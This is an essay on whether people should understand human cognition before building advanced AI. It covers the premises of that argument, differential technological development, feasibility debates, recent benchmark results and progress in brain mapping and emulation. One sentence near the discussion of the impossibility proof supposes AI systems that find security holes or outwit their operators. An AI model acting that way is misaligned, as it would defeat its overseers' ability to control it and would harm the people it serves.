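# Should we understand human intelligence before building artificial intelligence?

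## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. People outside the field often ask how we can build a mind when we do not understand our own. According to the understanding-first argument, which grows out of that question, humanity should understand its own cognition and institutions before it creates artificial minds.

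People can apparently build something that behaves a good deal like a mind without first having a theory of minds. In his conversation with the author Robert Wright, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk says his neuroscientist friends think science has barely begun to understand the brain, though he grants that they overstate it a little. Wright replies that engineers turned out not to need that understanding to build today's language models. Most of the disagreement is about whether people should build AI without it.

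Chatbots already exist, so the debate is mainly about more capable systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks people can. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

Some early writers on alignment wanted more than AI systems that do what their designers intend. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 called for machines "provably aligned with human values". An AI system could do exactly what its designers intend and still harm everyone else, if the designers have bad aims or answer to nobody. Engineers who solved alignment in the narrower sense would still have to decide which people's goals the machine should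 serve.

### What there is to understand

"We do not understand human intelligence" can refer to at least four different gaps, and closing one would not close the others.

The most obvious gap in our knowledge is how brain cells, by passing signals to one another, recognise a face or learn a language. Science and Culture Today's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026) quotes from *The Emergent Mind*, a 2025 book by the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri and the psychologist James McClelland. They call interactions between neurons "the engine of the mind", yet they concede that how people learn so efficiently "remains a mystery". Psychiatric Times (2026) similarly reports that a great deal is known about the brain's workings but almost nothing about what goes on inside the "black box". Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that we hardly understand how AI works either, and he wants physicists,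 neuroscientists and AI researchers to build one science that covers brains and machines.

A second gap in our understanding concerns human drives and values, and where they come from. Even a complete account of the brain's computations might not explain why people want what they want. The biologist Edward O. Wilson thought this gap dangerous in itself. Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson’s New Take on Human Nature* reports his view that our Stone Age emotions are still at war with our high technology. The gap also matters for alignment, because a designer who wants a machine to respect human values has to say what they are. Nielsen points out that cultures and individuals disagree about this, and that a single person often has conflicting views.

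Another gap in our understanding is consciousness, the fact that it feels like something to be a person. O'Connor (2026), in *The human brain is not a machine*, observes that nobody can agree on what consciousness is, let alone how or why it arises. She cites the science writer Michael Pollan, who ended a 280-page book on the problem by admitting that he knew less than when he began. Noah Smith, in *The moderately easy problem of consciousness* on his blog Noahpinion, argues that we should work out how humans become self-aware before deciding whether computers are. But he also thinks that nobody will ever fully explain how physical processes produce experience, since no one can check from outside whether another person is conscious. If he is right, requiring a full theory of consciousness before AGI would in effect ban AGI permanently.

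The last gap concerns groups. A laboratory, a court or a parliament can work out things that no member could alone, but it can also make mistakes that no member would have chosen. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger touch on this in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), where they object that comparing AI with individual intelligence misses something essential about human intelligence. Wilson's worry extended to institutions too. In a passage that Liebert reproduces on his blog, Wilson describes a civilisation with "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University, is harsher. It describes a self-assertive sort of human intelligence that treats every threat as external and never sees itself as the problem, and it finds that attitude in how people talk about controlling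 superintelligent AI.

Closing these gaps will take different experts and probably different amounts of time. Researchers can study why treaties hold or why committees fail without a theory of neurons, and even a finished theory would not answer either question.

### The five premises

Getting from "we do not understand this" to "we should wait" takes five steps:

1. Building artificial minds without the understanding is dangerous or wrong.
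2. People can gain the understanding in an acceptable time.
3. Having it would reduce the danger.
4. People can choose the order in which the understanding and the artificial minds arrive.
5. Waiting costs less than it saves.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true, so someone can share nearly all of the worry and still reject the advice to understand human intelligence first.

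Ignorance does not always make an action dangerous. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s without an agreed theory of how the drugs remove consciousness. Where ignorance about AI is dangerous, the missing knowledge may be about the machine rather than about humans. In *AI can’t just be built. It must be taught*, the neuroscientist Kim Dae-shik explains that researchers choose a model's overall architecture and training method, but the connections inside it form during training, so even its developers cannot predict with certainty how it will answer a given question. If that is the source of the danger, the natural remedy is to study AI models, and understanding human psychology better may do little to help. The word "wrong" in the first premise covers a different case. A perfectly safe machine might turn out to be self-aware, and then people who had put it to work without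 asking would have wronged it.

How long it would take to understand human intelligence depends heavily on which gap in our understanding a person has in mind. Some researchers doubt that this understanding can come first, because they expect to gain it by building AI. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* presents AI as a mirror for human intelligence. On that view, a long pause in building AI would delay the knowledge that the pause was meant to wait for.

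Even if the knowledge arrives in time, it might not help. Kim considers a complete human connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. He argues that nobody could use it to predict a person's choices perfectly, because it would show which neurons connect but not when, where or how strongly they send signals. Perfect prediction is a high standard, and rough predictions might be useful enough, but a major scientific advance can still leave the practical danger unchanged. It can even increase the danger if AI companies use what neuroscientists learn about how the brain works to build more powerful systems before anyone has worked out how to control them.

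Choosing to understand human intelligence first depends more on having the power to delay AI than on knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper about threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thinks it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states with limited surveillance. Competitors who fear losing a race have a further reason not to wait.

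An example with invented numbers illustrates the fifth premise. Suppose building AGI today carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and thirty years of study would cut that to 9 per cent. Two people could accept both figures, agree that the thirty years are available, and still disagree about whether one percentage point is worth going three decades without whatever AGI would have provided.

Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. By that rule, cutting existential risk by one percentage point outweighs almost any ordinary benefit. But the rule covers every existential risk, including those unrelated to AI. If superintelligence would have removed more than one percentage point of other risk over those thirty years, the rule favours not waiting. Bostrom argued in 2002 that getting superintelligence early is desirable, because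 it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which people have dangerous nanotechnology but no defence against it. Nielsen is not convinced by the example, noting that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends on a forecast of what AI would be used for, and knowing more about the human brain would not supply that forecast.

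### Changing the order without a ban

Bostrom doubts that bans can be watertight, but he thinks people can still affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps which ones come first. He calls the resulting policy differential technological development and defines it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gives special weight to technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, the policy means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

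The policy makes sense only if the order of inventions is not fixed in advance. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues that it often isn't, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, which makes their order partly accidental. He sees no strong reason why long-range sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas, though nobody can test this.

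Sandberg's survey of actual bans is stronger evidence. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a stake. AI partly fits both patterns. The most advanced systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want these systems.

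Bostrom was writing about technologies, and an understanding of human minds is not a technology in the usual sense. Later writers widened his idea, as the research group Convergence Analysis describes in an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing the competing terms. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Bostrom's policy is a special case of theirs. Applied to AI, their policy means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on making AI more capable, so that safe superhuman AI comes before any other superhuman AI. They thought good outcomes depended on solving certain problems in decision theory (how an agent ought to choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before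 the first superhuman AI.

The essayist Brian Tomasik brought the idea closer to the layperson's worry by tentatively suggesting that the social sciences be sped up relative to technology as a whole. He quoted Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Convergence Analysis adds a still broader category, differential progress, which also covers changes that are not mainly intellectual. One possible example it gives is the spread of democracy. People worked out the idea long ago, but some countries have not adopted it. The same may be true of part of the gap about institutions, because people sometimes know what would work better and do not do it.

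None of these writers shows that knowledge of human intelligence belongs on the risk-reducing side. That is a further claim, and Nielsen raises a problem for the whole approach, which is that well-informed people often disagree about which side a technology is on. Some tell him that devices connecting brains to computers are "obviously" defensive, because they might help people keep up with superintelligent machines. Others find them obviously offensive, because a company or a government could use them to influence or dominate the people who wear them. Even a missile shield, which seems defensive, may make a country more willing to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. Brain research is also hard to classify, since a discovery about how people learn from so few examples could both improve schools and give an AI company a better training method.

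### How much has to come first

What a supporter of the argument has to prove depends on how much they want done before anyone builds AGI.

The most demanding version is that nobody should build AGI until science has a settled account of human minds and of how societies decide. This version depends on the strongest form of every premise. It is also hard to say what would count as a settled account, and if nobody can tell when the condition has been met, it works like an indefinite ban.

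A more modest version is to understand only certain parts of human intelligence first. Someone might argue that researchers must learn where human drives come from, because AI designers will need to put something in their place, but that the study of colour vision can wait. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of problems to solve before the first superhuman AI is similarly selective, although its problems come from philosophy rather than brain science. Narrowing the goal makes the time premise much easier to defend, but supporters must show that understanding the chosen parts would reduce the danger, and that scientists can study them without also uncovering the parts that would speed up AI.

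The mildest version is to fund both equally, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari proposes. Nobody has to stop building anything, so this largely avoids the harm of delay, and the main cost is money. A practical argument for this kind of approach comes from Convergence Analysis, which tentatively suggests that advancing helpful work is often better than shutting down risky work, because people like technology and funding and will resist attempts to take them away. But equal spending does not guarantee any particular order, since AGI will still arrive first if the same sum buys faster progress in AI than in psychology or political reform.

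## Whether AI can be built without a theory of human intelligence

If engineers could not build AGI without first understanding the human mind, AI would stall until psychologists and neuroscientists had finished their work, and nobody would have to argue for waiting. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, describes a panel discussion of the layperson's question about building a mind. The AI researchers on the panel called it a trick question. They thought engineers should look for the principles behind intelligence rather than try to copy the brain.

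### The complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a more technical version of the layperson's thought in an MIT Technology Review article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity. Kurzweil argued that technologies improve exponentially. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

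Allen and Greaves replied that faster chips are not enough, because somebody has to write the software. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote, "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it.

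According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison against duplication, in which a programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still could not simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. They argued against starting from scratch on the grounds that AI research was far from the goal and that the complexity brake would slow it too. AI Impacts found too little support for these claims to judge them. Showing that researchers will miss a particular date would require measuring both how fast they are progressing and how far they have to go.

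In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued against Allen that the genome must contain the brain's basic design but holds far too little information to specify every connection separately. He concluded that the brain must reuse a smaller number of patterns, which leaves scientists less to work out than the wiring suggests. This is a reasonable argument about the size of the design, but a small design can still be very hard to understand.

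Both sides argued at length about how fast scientists would come to understand the brain, but the answer turned out to matter little for AI. Developers took the third route and built large networks that learned from data much of what Allen and Greaves had expected programmers to need a theory to write. The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience fairly.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more modest case in *Deep Learning* (2018), arguing that networks with many layers might be "approaching a wall" and that their builders should borrow from psychology. One of his complaints was that the networks needed too much data. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21, you can say at once whether you have one. The networks of 2018 could not learn from a definition like that and often needed thousands or millions of examples.

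Marcus also described a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return the number they were given, written in binary. He used only even numbers for training. The networks returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to produce a final 1. Marcus thought the deep learning of 2018 still had this weakness, working well near its training examples and poorly far from them.

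Marcus wanted AI researchers to study what infants seem to know from birth about space, time and objects, how common sense develops, and how people follow a story. But he thought it was premature to reverse engineer the brain, and might remain so for several decades. So even a leading critic of deep learning did not think a theory of the brain had to come before AI. Deep learning has not hit a limit where he expected it to. In his defence, current systems also run ordinary program code and use calculators, which is close to the mix of neural networks and symbolic methods he recommended.

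### Birds and boilers

People who think engineers can build AI before understanding human intelligence often point to aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Robitzski uses the example of the French engineer Clément Ader, who modelled his flying machines of the 1890s on bats. Robitzski credits him with several hundred metres of barely controlled flight, a distance that historians dispute, and asks why the Wright brothers are famous and Ader is not. This is weak evidence against copying nature, because the caption under Robitzski's own photograph attributes the lack of control to the steam engines and contains no criticism of the wings.

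Ganguli's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2018) examines the comparison between birds and planes more closely. Flying requires thrust to move forward and lift to stay up. Birds and planes produce thrust in very different ways, but a gliding bird and a plane both get lift from the shape of the wing, and the same laws of aerodynamics apply to both. The Wright brothers needed to understand lift, but not how a bird's muscles work. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure lift on model wings because they no longer trusted the published figures.

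The flight analogy therefore supports only part of the argument people use it for, because aircraft builders could ignore most of how birds fly but still had to account for the physics of flight. Ganguli hopes that scientists will find general laws of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics, but he does not claim that anyone has found them. AI developers instead have rules of thumb about how a network's errors fall as it gets more data and computing power, which are more like the Wrights' measurements than a theory of lift.

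Steam engines are a closer match, because engineers improved them for more than a century before anyone understood the basic science. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how such engines turn heat into work in 1824, and physicists settled the main laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

But boilers also exploded often. When the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi in 1865, more than a thousand people died. Physicists had known the laws of thermodynamics for over a decade by then. Explosions later became rare as engineers learned about metal plates, corrosion and safety valves, and as governments and insurers sent inspectors. So the steam engine is good evidence that people can build a technology without a theory of it, but not that they can do so safely. The knowledge that made boilers safe was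 also mostly about boilers, and the knowledge needed to make AI safe may likewise be mostly about AI rather than human intelligence. The analogy also fails because engineers could examine a burst boiler and build a better one, but nobody could do that after an AI accident that killed everyone.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text. The simplified steps below show where knowledge of the brain is used.

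1. Developers collect a vast amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. They set up a network of simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights start as random numbers.
3. The network takes in a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next.
4. The training program checks the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot.
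5. A procedure called back-propagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error.
6. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, which is called gradient descent. It repeats steps 3 to 6 an enormous number of times.
7. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

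Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The error is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.69.

No step requires anyone to know how a person understands a sentence. The network learns patterns from text people wrote, without a programmer having to state them. The last step requires people to judge which answer is better, but not to explain why. The idea of many simple connected units, used in step 2, is the main thing borrowed from the brain, and Marcus calls even that resemblance loose.

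The central procedure, back-propagation, may have no counterpart in the brain. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI implies for theories of human learning, describes current systems as using algorithms with "no known biological implementation". Ganguli illustrates the difficulty with a tennis player who mishits a ball. The brain has to find which of about 100 trillion connections to correct, and each connection can respond only to signals that physically reach it. Back-propagation calculates the correction for every weight from the error in the final output, and nobody knows how the brain manages without such a calculation.

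AI systems have also learned from more practice than people get. Ganguli mentions a speech recognition system that learned from 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, which would take a person 16 years to hear at two hours a day. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, played 4.9 million games against itself. A person would have to play 450 games a day for 30 years to match that. These figures are from 2018, and language models have since trained on far more. Developers used data and computing power to make up for what they did not know about human learning.

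### What neuroscience and psychology supplied

It would be wrong to conclude that brain science contributed nothing. Ganguli lists more than a dozen ideas that AI researchers took from it, including these:

| Idea in AI | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | The finding, about a century old, that thought arises from networks of separate, fairly simple cells |
| Convolutional networks, which recognise images | The layered visual system, and the way the visual cortex keeps a map of the scene |
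| Temporal difference learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) | Experiments on conditioning in animals |
| Attention, which lets a network give more weight to some of its input | Human attention |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent over-reliance on any of them | The randomness of activity in real neurons |

Some of these links are looser than others. Attention in a language model is a calculation of how heavily to weigh each earlier token, and it shares little with human attention beyond the general idea. Nobody can know whether engineers would have found these methods without the biology. The list does show that AI researchers borrowed individual findings, in some cases decades before the methods worked well, without needing a complete account of the brain.

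Ganguli himself thought that AI would need to borrow more from biology. His Stanford HAI essay called starting from random weights in a fairly uniform network "likely an infeasible path" to more general human-like intelligence, because evolution had given the brain many specialised parts. Developers followed roughly that path anyway, and have got further than his remark would suggest. A different kind of AGI might need to draw more on biology. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for instance, takes seriously the possibility that someone will build AGI on the brain's learning algorithms.

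### Where capability stands

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Astra has scored close to the maximum on two tests that their makers designed to be very hard for AI.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025 it had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since Epoch's corrections affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections could not plausibly explain most of the rise.

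The other is ARC-AGI-3, which puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives Astra two scores from the same day, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

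The Next Web reported that OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that contaminated training data, badly constructed tests and strategic optimisation have compromised prominent benchmarks. The errors in FrontierMath and the gap between Astra's two ARC scores show that test conditions do warrant suspicion. Even so, 62.7 per cent on the standard harness is far above March's 0.5 per cent.

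Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, especially in open-ended settings where the past is an unreliable guide to the future. They may be right that people can't be predicted, but a machine does not have to predict people to do their work, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their brains.

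Yann LeCun, who was director of AI research at Facebook when he sat on the 2017 panel, has a narrower doubt. He told the panel that researchers train neural networks in ways that are "nothing like how humans and animals train themselves", while babies learn a great deal about the physical world in their first months without anyone labelling it for them. He still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy (2026) reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión (2026) in *AGI has arrived*. Both may be right, but LeCun is recommending a different way of building AI, and he told the 2017 panel that engineers should take inspiration from biology but not copy it. If language models do stall, engineers will probably try another design long before anyone has a theory of the mind.

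### A proof that it cannot be done

The most ambitious case against feasibility is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no one can feasibly create a system with human-like cognition by training it on data. They accept that it is possible in principle, but argue that the computing time needed would grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish.

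They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has perfect data on how people behave and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

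Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like in situation *s*. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, a random guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε. This standard is very low, so the result is striking if it holds.

The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could run it on these strings. If it found a program that beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it failed, the second would be. Her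 method would then solve an intractable problem efficiently, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof switches from its original task to a more general one. The task begins with data about human behaviour, but the formal version requires a method that works on any data a computer could efficiently generate, including data from code designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is much more orderly than the output of such code. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Dr. Ingenia's method could work on human data and fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof would not hold.

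He tests the reasoning by replacing "human-like cognition" with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which computers have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof is easy to repair. A repaired version would need an exact definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for each learning method's inductive biases, the built-in leanings that suit it to some problems. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their structure suits images, and some other structure might suit human behaviour in the same way. One could look instead for a part of human behaviour that no program can learn, perhaps by arguing that people can carry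 out any algorithm. But people have limited working memory and mostly follow algorithms that someone has already written down.

The rebuttal seems right, but Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour may still turn out to be too hard to learn from data, and nobody has shown that AGI is inevitable.

Even a sound proof would support the understanding-first argument less than it might seem to. Van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems that people can build soon "at best decoys" of human cognition, but systems that find security holes or outwit their operators can do harm whether or not they think as people do. If AGI were impossible, there would also be no need to delay building it until we understood human intelligence.

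Engineers have already built systems that solve research-level mathematics without a settled theory of how mathematicians do it. Their progress may still stop short of AGI, but nobody can count on that to delay AI until we understand the mind. Anyone who favors waiting therefore has to defend the first premise, that building AGI without that understanding is dangerous or wrong even if it is feasible.

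## How much of human intelligence is understood, and how long the rest may take

AI developers have not waited to understand the mind, so anyone who wants them to wait has to say for how long. Neuroscientists can track their progress by counting the brain cells they have mapped and recorded, whereas progress on values or institutions is hard even to define.

Neuroscientists already know a good deal about individual brain cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which researchers recorded from people's brains with fine electrodes. Leonard and colleagues (2024) recorded 685 neurons in eight people listening to speech, and found that single cells responded to features such as consonants, vowels and pitch. Jamali and colleagues (2024) found cells in three people that responded to the meanings of words. But a human brain has about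 86 billion neurons, and knowing what a few hundred of them respond to does not explain how a person follows a conversation.

### What neuroscientists have mapped

To find out how neurons work together, researchers usually want to know which ones connect. They preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices far thinner than a hair, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

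| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Connections | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 | Traced by hand |
| Half of a fruit fly's brain | 2020 | 25,000 | 21 million | Complete |
| 1 cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells at first release |
| 1 cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | 84,000 to 120,000 | about 523 million | Unfinished |
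| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 2026 | over 166,000 | 125 million | Complete |

The worm map took ten to fifteen years, depending on the account. Its makers' computer was too weak, so they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine slices from five worms. By 2021 researchers could map eight worms in two years, according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026).

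MICrONS is the landmark project for the mouse. The biologist Francis Crick had given a complete map of one cubic millimetre of brain, with the activity of its cells, as an example of something impossible to ask for. Zimmer (2025) reports that more than 100 scientists achieved it 46 years later, collecting 1.6 petabytes of data from less than 1 per cent of a mouse's brain. The sample holds more than 4 kilometres of neuronal wiring, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*. Dawn's *Scientists produce painstaking wiring diagram of mouse's brain* (2025) puts the number of neurons in it at about 84,000, while Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about 120,000. Princeton University (2025), a partner in the project, said proofreading was still going on.

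The main results of 2026 concern the fruit fly. In June a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. The team found that local circuits often control a movement without a single command centre in the brain (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). A map of a male fly followed in September. Januszewski and Jain, who helped make it at Google, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026), though Zanichelli and colleagues had listed a version of it the year before. A fully proofread map of a zebrafish larva's brain should come next. That brain has only about 100,000 neurons, but the map would be the first such map from an animal with a backbone.

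### Why a wiring map is not an understanding

Neuroscientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts to model a worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, and still aims to make it follow scents, seek a comfortable temperature and learn. Zhao and colleagues (2024) modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and reproduced its zigzag path towards an attractive chemical. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the worm's wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in their results held, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

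One reason for the slow progress is that, as Kim pointed out, a connectome does not show how strongly neurons signal to one another. It usually does not show how easily each neuron fires, either. Jain and Lichtman point out that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without any change visible under a standard microscope. A connectome also shows only a single moment, while the connections change as the animal learns.

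Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on neurons in the worm with light and measured how the others responded, testing 23,433 pairs in all. The signals often did not go where the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their connections.

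The worm may be an unusually hard case, though, because it relies heavily on signals that bypass the wiring, and many of its neurons do not fire in the all-or-nothing way that most human neurons do. Researchers have got further with the fly. Models built on its connectome correctly predicted how some circuits for feeding and grooming work, so a good wiring map can explain much about particular behaviours, even if it does not explain the whole animal.

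### The recordings that nobody can make

Zanichelli and colleagues identify three problems that affect work on every species. Scientists do not know which biological details a faithful brain model needs, and they have no standard way to judge whether a model is faithful. They are also much better at mapping brains than at recording their activity.

The third problem is worst in humans. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best results cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, about half of the worm's neurons and about 1 per cent of a mouse's. In people, Chung and colleagues (2022) recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time from a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. Brain scans such as functional MRI cover the whole brain, but they average the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. The methods that work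 on fish need genetic modification and a brain that light can pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

Crick called a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue impossible, and one has since been made, which is a reason to be careful with the word "permanently". But a preserved brain can be stored until someone builds a faster microscope, whereas measuring a living one requires the person's consent and has to leave the brain alive.

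The proposed workaround is to study small animals in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, learn to predict activity from structure, and apply the result to a human connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues describe that prediction as an unsolved problem. How long it will take to understand the human brain cell by cell therefore depends on a discovery that nobody has made and that more microscopes will not guarantee.

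Understanding human intelligence may not require as much detail as a connectome provides. Psychologists learned a great deal about memory without one, by giving people lists of words to remember.

### Sandberg's simulation

A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. A team could copy a brain this way without understanding it, as someone can photocopy a book in a language they cannot read. Still, researchers could stop a working copy, change one thing and run it again, which would make the original far easier to study.

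Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive. He wrote a program that generated 100,000 possible futures, choosing the uncertain quantities at random each time. For each future it did the following:

1. It chose how much detail an emulation would need, usually somewhere near the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. This set the computing power required.
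2. It chose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It drew a curve for the future price of computing, based on past prices but allowed to level off. The year in which the budget could buy enough power became the hardware date.
4. It chose a year within the next thirty for serious work on scanning whole brains to begin. It then added a scanning time, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10.
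5. From the same starting year, it added a separate time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This was much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. It took the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation:

*T* = max(*T*_hardware, *T*_scanning, *T*_neuroscience)

With invented dates of 2050 for hardware, 2041 for scanning and 2072 for neuroscience, emulation would arrive in 2072.

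Among the simulated futures in which emulation arrived, it came before 2064 in half. It came before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent of them, before 2053 in a quarter and before 2080 in three quarters. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became good enough for emulation. When Sandberg used an older set of computing prices, the median arrival date moved only to 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51 per cent of the futures.

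He advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. His guess about how long the neuroscience will take is the weakest, and it matters most to the understanding-first argument. He assumed that the problem of turning a scan into a model can be solved, but thought there was most likely no way to estimate how long such an open-ended problem would take.

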